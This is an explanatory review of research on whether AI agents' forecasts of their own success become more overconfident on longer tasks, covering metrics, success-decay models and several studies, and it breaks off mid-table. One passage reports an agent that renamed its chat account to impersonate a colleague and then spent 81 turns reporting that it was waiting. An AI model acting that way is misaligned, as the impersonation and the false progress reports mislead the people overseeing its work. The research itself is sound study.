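# Evidence on whether language-model agents grow more overconfident as tasks get longer

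## What overconfidence and task length mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question in one go, an agent runs a command, reads the output, uses it to choose the next action, and repeats this until it stops or hits a limit. People use agents to repair software, query databases and find obscure facts on the web. They would like to know, preferably early, whether the result will be any good, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the agent for the probability that it will succeed. An agent is overconfident when the probabilities it gives are higher than its actual success rate.

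Research on this is new, although studies of how well language models judge their answers to single questions go back years. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and found almost no work on agents from before 2024, many papers from 2025, and rapid growth in 2026. Agents took on longer jobs over the same years, which raised the worry that their forecasts might get worse on the jobs that take a person longest to check.

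### One bug fix

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) starts with the everyday case of an engineer who wants a coding agent to fix an error in an authentication service, the part of a system that logs people in. The agent gets the bug report and the code. It searches for the file behind the error message, opens it, changes a few lines and submits the change as a patch. Each action, together with the response it gets, is one step, and the whole sequence of steps is one run.

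A run is a verified success when something other than the agent's own report establishes that it succeeded. For code, this is usually a set of tests that the agent never sees. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 186 tasks in which agents build whole codebases, gives the agent a tool for announcing that it has finished, but counts the task as solved only if the code passes every hidden test. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a weaker check for web research tasks, having a language model compare the agent's final answer with the known one.

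Before any code exists, the engineer gets a forecast that the patch has a 72% chance of working. The forecast rises to 78% partway through the work and 92% once the patch is complete. She then asks for a hostile review, which still puts the chance at 85%, but the patch fails.

One failure proves little, since forecasts of 85% ought to miss about one time in seven. Overconfidence shows up only over many runs.

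### What a forecast is, and when to ask for it

A forecast here is the stated probability that the whole run will succeed. Kaddour and colleagues write it as P(IS), "probability that I succeed", and adapted it from an older measure for factual questions, the probability "that I know". They define it relative to the information available at the time of asking. That information changes as the run goes on, so the forecast can depend on when it is requested.

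Before the run, the forecaster may have very little information. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and frontier models on terminal tasks, each model saw only the task instruction, and its forecast was the mean of five estimates. Kaddour and colleagues also let the forecaster read the code, but not run or change it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut switched off reasoning for short tasks, because a model could otherwise solve the whole problem in its hidden reasoning before predicting success.

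Barkan and colleagues asked for a new forecast after every tool call as agents worked on real software issues, with a budget of 70 calls each. Kaddour and colleagues asked at 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps. Both teams asked again about the finished work. Barkan and colleagues had agents forecast their own runs, while Kaddour and colleagues gave the forecasting to a separate agent built on the same model.

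Step confidence, the stated probability that a single step is correct, differs from a forecast of whether the whole run will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that long tasks usually allow many valid routes, so it may be unclear whether a given step was correct even though it is clear whether the run succeeded. Multiplying step confidences together also does not reliably give a correct forecast, as Lin and colleagues show with a two-step run whose outcome depends on one fair coin flip. If heads makes both steps succeed and tails makes both fail, a confidence of 50% is exactly right for each step and the product is 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If heads makes only the first step succeed and tails only the second, 50% is still exactly right for each step and the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

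### Where the number comes from

A stated number is the probability the model writes when a prompt asks for one. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text while generating it. Researchers combine these into one score per step or per run. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a coding agent's run would succeed, using activations from the points where the agent had just written out an action.

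Most of the evidence concerns confidence that models state as a number, largely because anyone who can prompt a model can ask it for one, while probes require access to its internals. Li and colleagues had to exclude all closed-weight models from their comparison of stated confidence with token probabilities because the token-level data was unavailable.

Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not match whatever actually guides its choices. They partly checked this in an experiment that offered models a series of coding contracts, each of which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The stated probabilities strongly predicted which contracts the models accepted. This is decent support for taking the stated probabilities seriously, but it comes from one-step coding tasks, not long runs.

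### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose an agent makes ten runs and forecasts 80% for each. Three succeed.

The signed gap is the mean forecast minus the verified success rate, so a mean forecast of 0.80 and a success rate of 0.30 give a gap of +0.50. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Barkan and colleagues, Kaddour and colleagues and *Blind Spots* all use this measure, with small differences in how they calculate it. *Blind Spots*, for instance, has each model attempt every task several times, counts attempts that crash as failures, and gives each task equal weight.

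Expected calibration error (ECE) compares forecasts with success rates in groups of runs that have similar forecasts. It is the average absolute difference between each group's average forecast and its success rate, weighted by group size. All ten runs have the same forecast, so they form one group, and ECE is 0.50.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better. Here it is (3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.46.

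AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed run, with a tie counting as half. All 21 possible pairs are ties, so AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

Suppose the agent had said 30% each time. Its forecasts would match the observed frequencies, so it would be calibrated, and both the gap and ECE would drop to zero. AUROC would still be 0.5, so the forecasts wouldn't help an engineer with time to review four of ten patches choose which four. The table adds two more cases, with one ECE group for each distinct forecast.

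| Forecasts for ten runs, three of them successful | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every run | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 30% for every run | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% for the three successes, 80% for the seven failures | +0.53 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 60% for five of the failures, 0% for the other five runs | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

The agent that forecasts 90% and 80% is the most overconfident of the four, but it separates good runs from bad perfectly. A user who knew it was overconfident could make very good use of its forecasts. The agent that forecasts 60% and 0% has a gap of zero only because its errors cancel, and its forecasts are misleading. So a finding about the gap does not carry over to AUROC, or vice versa.

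Two of the measures need care. ECE depends on how the researcher draws the groups, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which method comes out ahead. AUROC is hard to interpret when a study pools steps from many runs. Hathidara lists three unrelated reasons why a forecast made at some step might rank correctly: the task is easy, this attempt is going well, or the run is nearly over. The user learns something about this particular attempt only in the second case.

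### Measuring length

Some measures of length describe a run. The step number is how many steps the agent has taken so far, and it is known while the agent works. The total number of steps and the fraction of the run completed, which is the step number divided by that total, are known only when the run ends. Step 20 is the end of a 20-step run but a quarter of the way through an 80-step run, so graphs of the same data by step number and by fraction can look quite different.

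The size of a step also varies between studies. The coding agents that Mammen and colleagues studied had to send one command or block of code at a time. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, let an agent send a whole batch of commands, including loops, in a single turn. The same work would give very different step counts under the two set-ups.

Task length can also be measured by the agent's own running time, but that depends on the provider's hardware as well as on the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore uses the hours a skilled human needs. METR mostly pays professionals to do the tasks and averages their times. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task usually takes them much less than two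 hours. METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

The time a human needs for a task and the number of subgoals in it don't depend on what the agent does. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) count nested subgoals and the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 counts as eight actions, however many a real agent takes. If an agent spends fifty actions failing at something simple, they regard it as having failed repeatedly at a short task.

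These measures can give very different lengths for the same run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, copy it, and start a server. The agent instead renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run was long by step count, with 98 actions over 22 minutes, but the task was short by number of subgoals. The agent made only two changes outside itself, which were renaming the account and sending the misdirected message.

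Failure makes runs longer, and repeated errors can turn a twenty-step job into an eighty-step one. If a study sorts runs by steps taken, many of its long runs will therefore be ones that went badly, and an agent whose forecast of success stays the same will look more overconfident on them.

Developers of task datasets often report a task's length as the number of turns a model takes, but Huang and colleagues found that this number largely reflects the model's habits. When the researchers told agents their turn limit and enforced it, agents could pass 94% of the solved tasks in four machine-generated datasets within three turns.

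### Two meanings of "grows with length"

The claim that overconfidence grows with length conflates two questions: whether agents are more overconfident on long tasks than on short ones, and whether an agent becomes more overconfident as a single run goes on.

An agent can be more overconfident on long tasks without becoming more overconfident during a run, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an agent forecasts an 80% chance of success on every task and never revises it. If it succeeds on 70% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, the gap between its forecast and its success rate is +0.10 on short tasks and +0.50 on long ones, but the gap doesn't change during any run. A second agent starts every run at 60%, raises its forecast to 90% by the end, and succeeds half the time on both short and long tasks. Its gap widens from +0.10 to +0.40 during each run, but is no larger on long tasks than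 on short ones.

Each run has one outcome, so the success rate for a fixed set of runs stays constant as they progress, and the gap between forecasts and success can widen only if the forecasts rise. The set changes, however, when short runs finish and drop out of the average. Between short and long tasks, both the forecasts and the success rate can change. An agent might sensibly lower its forecasts for longer tasks and still have a growing gap because its success rate falls faster. METR's curves show success falling on tasks that take humans longer.

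Before giving an agent a week-long job, a user needs to know whether agents are more overconfident on longer tasks than on shorter ones. Knowing how overconfidence changes within a run helps the user decide whether to believe an optimistic progress report at step 40.

A third question is whether stronger models narrow the gap, but a smaller gap may reflect better work rather than better self-knowledge. Suppose a better model replaces the one that forecast 80% and succeeded three times in ten. It also forecasts 80% every time, but it succeeds six times in ten. The gap shrinks from +0.50 to +0.20, though the forecasts are no better and AUROC is still 0.5. At a success rate of 90%, the gap could not exceed +0.10 even if the model forecast 100% every time. Telling better work from better self-knowledge requires separate figures for forecasts and success rates, along with some measure of ranking.

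## Why the gap might grow with length, and when it would not

An agent becomes more overconfident as tasks get longer if its success rate falls by more than its forecasts of success do. An agent that lowers its forecasts enough may avoid this or even become underconfident.

### How success falls with length

Ord (2025) proposed the simplest model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by how long the work takes a human. The chance of success then falls exponentially with length, and each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

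Under this model, the half-life determines the rest of the curve. The task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 of the half-life, and the length for 99% should be about one seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the METR data that Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had forecast an 80% chance of success on every task, it would have been about right on 15-minute tasks and overconfident by 30 percentage points on 59-minute ones.

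Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If so, the agents in the data were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

METR fits a different curve:

success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as t increases. The formula is equivalent to 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between about 0.8 and 1.

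The two curves differ most on long tasks. At four times the 50% horizon, Ord's model gives a success rate of 6%, while METR's gives 20% if β is 1. The data do not clearly favour one shape. METR tested how well various curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, but several others came close.

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March 2026. Changing the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes lowered the estimate to 9 hours, because the fitted curve could then fall more steeply. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on those tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.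 An hour-long task was at the limit for the best agents of early 2025 but is short for today's, so the relevant measure for overconfidence is a task's length relative to the agent's horizon.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An agent with a fixed forecast should therefore be about as overconfident on a 30-minute task as on a 2-minute one.

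### Does each step get riskier?

Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Gus Hamilton fitted curves that let the rate change with task length, and it appeared to decline. Ord then concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

Zhao objects that a success curve cannot show this, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose the chance of failure at each step is 0.1% in half the tasks and 3% in the other half. Average success is then 48% at 100 steps and 41% at 200. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, success would have fallen from 48% to 23%. The risk seems to fall with length, although it never changes within any task, because agents have failed most of the hard tasks by step 100 and most of the remaining runs are on easy ones. Zhao proves that METR's curve, when β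 is below 1, is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. A forecast of 50% for each of these tasks would be well calibrated on average but nearly useless for predicting whether the agent would succeed on a particular task.

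To find out whether steps get riskier, researchers have to check the steps themselves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task simple enough to allow this. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, it looks up the number for a given word and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so the model can fail only in carrying out the instructions.

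All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so wrong totals carried over from earlier turns do not explain the decline.

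To find out why accuracy fell over many turns, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models still did worse than at the start when the history had no errors, which suggests that the length of the text itself lowers accuracy. The largest models lost almost no accuracy with an error-free history, but like the smaller ones, they made more mistakes when the history contained mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

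Longer tasks can still lower accuracy in models that reason, though. In four preregistered experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao found that accuracy on the same opening steps was lower every time the model had to do twice as many steps instead of only those. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

Both experiments use artificial tasks, and Sinha and colleagues tested models from 2025. Still, the experiments show how an agent could judge its reliability accurately on short tasks but not on long ones. If the agent learns from ten-step jobs that it gets 99% of steps right, that figure may be too high for the first ten steps of a hundred-step job.

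### Two worked cases

Suppose for now that each step an agent takes has a 1% chance of being fatal, meaning that the run can no longer succeed. The chance of success over n steps is then 0.99ⁿ. Suppose also that the agent forecasts an 80% chance of success for every task.

| Steps | Forecast | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.61 | +0.19 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.37 | +0.43 |
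| 200 | 0.80 | 0.13 | +0.67 |

The agent is underconfident on tasks of up to 22 steps and overconfident on longer ones, and the gap approaches 0.80 as length increases. Length matters here only because it lowers the success rate. Anything else that made tasks harder would do the same, which is one way to get what psychologists call the hard–easy effect.

A second agent does take length into account. It estimates that each step has a 99% chance of being safe, so it forecasts a 0.99ⁿ chance that all n steps are safe. In fact, only 97% of its steps are safe.

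| Steps | Forecast | Success rate | Signed gap | Forecast ÷ success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.737 | +0.17 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.218 | +0.39 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.048 | +0.32 | 7.7 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.002 | +0.13 | 59 |

This gap peaks at about 54 steps and then shrinks as both numbers approach zero. The same agent's overconfidence would therefore appear to grow with length in a study of 10- to 50-step tasks and to shrink in a study of 100- to 200-step tasks. The ratio of forecast to success rate grows throughout. At 200 steps, the agent forecasts that about one run in seven will succeed, but only about one in 440 does. The ratio is therefore more useful than the gap for deciding whether to start a batch of 200-step jobs.

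The agents' forecasts also differ in how well they rank runs. The agent that always forecasts 80% has an AUROC of 0.5. If the second agent made equal numbers of runs at the four lengths, its AUROC would be 0.89, because it gives higher forecasts to shorter tasks, which succeed more often. Its forecasts still would not show which of two 50-step runs was going to fail.

The second agent at least multiplies correctly, which people often fail to do. Psychologists have long found that people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in the early 1970s, most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing it each time, to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The first bet had a 48% chance of winning and the second had a 50% chance. A common explanation is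 that people start from the 90% and do not adjust down far enough. An agent that did the same would be overconfident on long tasks even if it knew exactly how reliable its steps were.

### Why multiplying can go wrong

Multiplying correct step probabilities can also give the wrong answer, as Lin and colleagues show with the two-step run that depends on a single coin flip. The general formula for two steps is:

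P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two steps, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. In the coin example both rates are 0.5, so the formula reduces to 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which is 0.5 when the two steps always succeed or fail together (ρ = 1) and 0 when exactly one of them succeeds (ρ = −1).

Real steps are usually more reliable than that. For two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the formula gives the run a success rate of 0.81 + 0.09ρ. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, the run succeeds 85.5% of the time, so the product, 81%, is too low. A positive correlation raises the success rate because it concentrates the failures in fewer runs. A negative correlation makes the product too high, but here only slightly, because the run succeeds 80% of the time even if the two steps never fail together.

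When an early mistake makes a later one more likely, an agent that multiplies the average success rates of its steps will underestimate its chance of completing the task. The later step's average already includes the runs in which an earlier mistake spoiled it, so multiplying the averages counts that damage even in runs where the first step went well.

The error can grow with task length. Lin and colleagues compare a step's success rate in runs with no earlier failure to its average over all runs. If R is the share of runs with no earlier failure and p is the step's average success rate, the difference is ρ √(p(1 − p)) √((1 − R)/R), where ρ is now the correlation between the step's success and having no earlier failure. For a step with a 95% average success rate and a correlation of 0.05, the difference is 0.004 when 90% of runs have had no earlier failure and 0.033 when only 10% have. Lin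 and colleagues also found the product too low in simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps.

The chance that no step fails is the product of each step's chance of success given that every earlier step succeeded. This is true however the steps depend on one another. These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate for late steps in long tasks, because few runs get that far without a failure.

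All of this assumes that one failed step ruins the run, which isn't true of agents that can recover by retrying a failed command or changing their plan. Suppose 3% of steps go wrong but the agent repairs two thirds of them, so only 1% are fatal. It would succeed on 37% of 100-step tasks. If it correctly estimated that each step had a 97% chance of going right and multiplied those chances together, it would forecast 5%. Its gap would be −0.32, the same size as the second agent's at 100 steps, but from underconfidence rather than overconfidence.

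How often agents recover from mistakes depends on the task as well as the model. Lin and colleagues note that an agent can easily undo opening the wrong file but may have no way to undo an email to the wrong person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found, in a sample of 63 failed runs, that newer models adapted to their mistakes much more than older ones, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. If this trend continues, multiplying an agent's confidence in each step will become a worse way to forecast success.

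Multiplying the step probabilities gives the right result if a step counts as correct only when the run can still succeed after it. But nobody can observe during a run whether a step meets this definition. Estimating whether it does amounts to forecasting the outcome of the run, which is the problem the step confidences were meant to solve.

### A test on chains of four questions

Lin and colleagues checked how much these effects matter by giving a model chains of four unrelated questions, either maths word problems or trivia. A chain succeeded only if all four answers were correct. The model answered the questions either in one conversation or in separate ones, which made four conditions with 150 chains each. Because the questions were unrelated, only a shared conversation could link the errors.

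The model's confidence in single answers had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.20. When the researchers multiplied the four confidences to forecast success on the whole chain, the ECE rose to between 0.36 and 0.53. Multiplication can produce a rise like this. A model that states 95% confidence in each answer and gets 77% right is overconfident by 0.18 per question. Over four questions, it forecasts an 81% chance of success and succeeds 35% of the time, a gap of 0.46.

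Errors were measurably correlated in only one condition, maths problems in a shared conversation. The correlation there was 0.089, and the evidence for it is weak: the 95% interval runs from 0.023 to 0.159, with no correction for having run four tests. Lin and colleagues attribute +0.468 of the overestimate in this condition to compounded overconfidence about the steps and +0.048 to dependence between them. But by their formula, multiplying the step probabilities gives too low a result when errors are positively correlated, so dependence probably reduces the overestimate instead of adding to it. Either way, its effect is about a tenth the size of that from compounded overconfidence.

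The researchers also trained a simple model to turn the four confidences into a forecast for the chain. It ignored dependence between the answers and still removed most of the error, so the main problem on these chains was that the language model overrated its individual answers. The test does not show how much dependence matters for real agents, whose later steps build on earlier steps.

### What each explanation predicts

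The explanations predict different patterns when researchers compare short tasks with long ones.

| What the agent does | Its forecasts on longer tasks | Its signed gap on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every task the same forecast | Stay the same | Grows, then levels off near the forecast |
| Overrates each step and multiplies | Fall too slowly | Grows, peaks and shrinks, while the ratio of forecast to success keeps growing |
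| Rates steps correctly for short tasks, but gets less accurate on long ones | Fall too slowly | Grows from zero, then shrinks once success is rare |
| Multiplies correct step success rates when its errors tend to occur together | Fall too fast | Becomes negative, then returns towards zero |
| Multiplies correct step success rates but can repair mistakes | Fall too fast | Becomes negative, then returns towards zero |

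These patterns concern forecasts made before the work starts. For the gap to grow during a run, the agent has to raise its forecast more than the evidence justifies, most likely because it misses its own fatal mistakes. If each step of a 100-step task has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, an accurate agent forecasts a 37% chance of success at the start. If it never notices a fatal mistake and assumes that all has gone well so far, its later forecasts depend only on the number of steps left. They rise to 61% at step 50 and 100% at the end, while the actual success rate stays at 37%, so the gap grows from zero to +0.24 and then +0.63.

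An agent that spotted every fatal mistake immediately would also raise its forecast in the runs that were going well, but its forecast would drop to zero in the others, and its average across all runs would stay at 37%. A rising forecast in a single run therefore doesn't show overconfidence. A rising average over a fixed set of runs means the forecasts were too low at the start, are too high later, or both. The agent that misses its mistakes would also end longer tasks more overconfident, with a gap of +0.10 after 10 steps and +0.87 after 200.

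## Comparisons between shorter and longer tasks

The most direct way to test whether overconfidence grows with task length is to give agents short and long tasks, ask them to forecast their success on each, and compare how far the forecasts exceed actual success rates. The parts of the long tasks should be no harder than the short tasks, or the comparison will reflect difficulty as well as length. No published study appears to have run this experiment. Some researchers have varied task length without asking for forecasts, while others have compared forecasts across difficulty levels or benchmarks without holding difficulty fixed.

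### Length without forecasts

Wang and colleagues built the kind of tasks this experiment requires by lengthening short ones. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. In operating-system and database tasks, they added steps that even an ideal agent could not skip, such as a permission check or another filter. In web and simulated robot tasks, they joined several independent tasks into one, so each part stayed as hard as before, except that the agent had to keep track of several goals.

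Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude models did worse as tasks got longer, and planning errors and forgotten constraints became the main causes of failure. An agent that has forgotten a constraint will probably not notice breaking it, so failures like these might not lower its confidence. However, the experiment measured only success and the causes of failure, not confidence.

*InteractiveWorld* (2026) includes a similar test of eight models on 120 tasks from six families. It measures length by the number of actions in a reference solution, scaled so that the shortest task in each family is 0 and the longest is 1. Longer tasks had lower success rates even after accounting for differences between families. However, tasks within a family can also differ in difficulty, and the researchers say the association does not prove that length causes failure. This test also measured only success, not confidence.

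Grouping runs by the number of steps the agent took would be easier, since any log contains that number, but struggling agents take more steps. Figures in *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) give an idea of how much this could matter. A DeepSeek model working on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, succeeded in 88.7% of runs with 1 to 20 actions and 6.9% of runs with 61 to 100. If the agent had forecast an 80% chance of success every time, its forecast minus its success rate would have been −0.09 in the shorter runs and +0.73 in the longer ones. Some of that difference would come from harder questions and some from the agent continuing to search after it had gone wrong.

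The success rate at a given step count also depends on how the agent works. On a set of software issues, runs of 61 to 100 actions succeeded 50.0% of the time with the paper's method and 34.7% of the time with ReAct, a common agent design. The two groups of runs may cover different issues.

### Easy and hard tasks

*Uncertainty in Action* (2025) compares the confidence of embodied agents, which perceive and act in a physical or simulated environment, on easy, medium and hard tasks. The agents ran on GPT-4V, a 2023 model. The researchers tried several ways of prompting for confidence and found that ECE rose with difficulty, by as much as 0.20. The table gives the results for one of these methods, self-intervention. The last column is calculated from the others.

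| Tasks | Success rate | ECE | AUROC | Possible signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92% | 0.26 | 0.76 | −0.26 to −0.10 |
| Medium | 44% | 0.35 | 0.51 | −0.35 to +0.35 |
| Hard | 12% | 0.35 | 0.52 | +0.11 to +0.35 |

The last column assumes that the ECE and the success rate refer to the same outcomes. On the easy tasks, the ECE was 0.26. The agents failed only 8% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.08 of that, and the rest must be underconfidence. On the hard tasks, the ECE was 0.35. The agents succeeded only 12% of the time, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.12, and the rest must be overconfidence. The agents therefore went from underconfident to overconfident, which is a bigger change than the rise in ECE.

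This looks like the hard–easy effect, and the same pattern would appear whether the hard tasks were longer or just difficult for other reasons. The prompt also made a large difference. On medium tasks, asking the model to reason step by step lowered the expected calibration error from 0.35 to 0.22.

GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, comes closer to grouping tasks by length. Its designers sorted the questions into three levels, roughly by how many steps and tools a person would need. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that agents' calibration and their ability to tell successes from failures both get modestly worse on the harder levels on average, but the pattern varies considerably between models. This may be the most relevant comparison of forecasts so far, but it is weak evidence, because questions that need more steps and tools are usually harder in other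 ways too, and the average is a poor guide to any particular agent.

### Different benchmarks

Calibration differs far more between benchmarks. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) measured agents' stated confidence before applying the correction method the paper proposes. The agents wrote Python code that could call tools such as web search, gave a final answer, and then stated their confidence in it as a percentage. A second model judged the answers and agreed with human experts on 90–95% of a sample.

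| Benchmark | Type of question | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Factual questions | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Problems that challenge human experts | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |

ECE rises with the difficulty of the questions. An agent that always stated 85% confidence would produce the same three ECEs if it got 73%, 40% and 19% of the questions right, however many steps it took. AUROC hardly differs across the three benchmarks, so the agents were about equally poor at telling right answers from wrong ones on each. GPQA and HLE have nearly the same Brier score.

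Harder questions may well have led to longer runs, and Zhang and colleagues note that run length varies substantially with task complexity. The comparison cannot separate difficulty from run length. The researchers also made GPQA harder by removing its multiple-choice options, so the agents had to produce the answers themselves. That can raise the error rate without adding subgoals to the question.

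Length alone does not explain the ordering. GAIA tasks often require long plans and several tools, yet the agents were better calibrated on GAIA than on GPQA and HLE, the two sets of difficult exam questions. Zhang and colleagues measured calibration using the probabilities the model assigned to the text of its last step, and reported an ECE of 0.101 on SimpleQA, 0.382 on GAIA, 0.424 on GPQA and 0.686 on HLE.

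*When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) seems to show the opposite. It covers six open models with at most 14 billion parameters and derives their confidence from entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Average ECE on GAIA was 0.790, far higher than on any of the study's reasoning benchmarks. On GAIA, 41% of answers were confident but wrong, compared with an average of 15% on the reasoning benchmarks.

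These models were small, and GAIA was probably very hard for them. If nearly all of the error was overconfidence, they succeeded on at most about 21% of the tasks. The researchers also found that correct answers depended directly on whether the first round of tool calls worked, and a model's uncertainty about its own words may not reflect whether those calls worked. Moving from a reasoning benchmark to GAIA adds tools, steps and difficulty together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. The same problem would affect a comparison of the forecasts that Barkan and colleagues collected on one-step coding problems and on multi-step software issues.

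Giving different systems the same questions removes differences between the questions, but not between the systems. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a benchmark of difficult web searches in Chinese, found these results for four search products:

| System | Accuracy | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 42.9% | 9 |
| Doubao (Deep Search) | 26.0% | 61 |
| Perplexity (Research) | 22.6% | 53 |
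| DeepSeek (Standard) | 4.8% | 66 |

The spread is about as wide as the one across Zhang and colleagues' three benchmarks, even though every system had the same questions. Accuracy explains only part of it, since Doubao got more questions right than Perplexity but was worse calibrated. Some models without any browsing also got more than 20% right, so one system may directly answer a question that another needs a long search to answer. Comparing systems with and without browsing would not isolate the effect of length either, because browsing adds information as well as steps.

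### How long agents expect to take

An agent can't sensibly lower its forecasts on longer tasks unless it can tell which tasks are longer. Researchers have tested this by asking models how long they will take to complete tasks.

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate how long each of 68 tasks would take them before they started it. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's were 3.6 times. These two models tended to give longer estimates for longer tasks, but the other two, both small open models, did not. Estimates from one of the small models, OLMo3-7B, were 1.8 times the actual time on easy tasks but only 0.39 times on very hard ones.

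Garikaparthi then gave agents six multi-step tasks, such as debugging a project with multiple files and building a test suite. Their time estimates were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for tasks that had taken 10 minutes. The errors were the same size whether or not the agent had succeeded. Six tasks are too few to show how the error changes with length.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) used 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to research projects. They tested Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Each agent forecast its running time for a task in one session and did the task in another, with no time limit.

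| Model | Median forecast | Median running time | Typical error | Average overestimate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6× | 1.3× | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9× | 1.4× | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8× | 3× | 0.89 |

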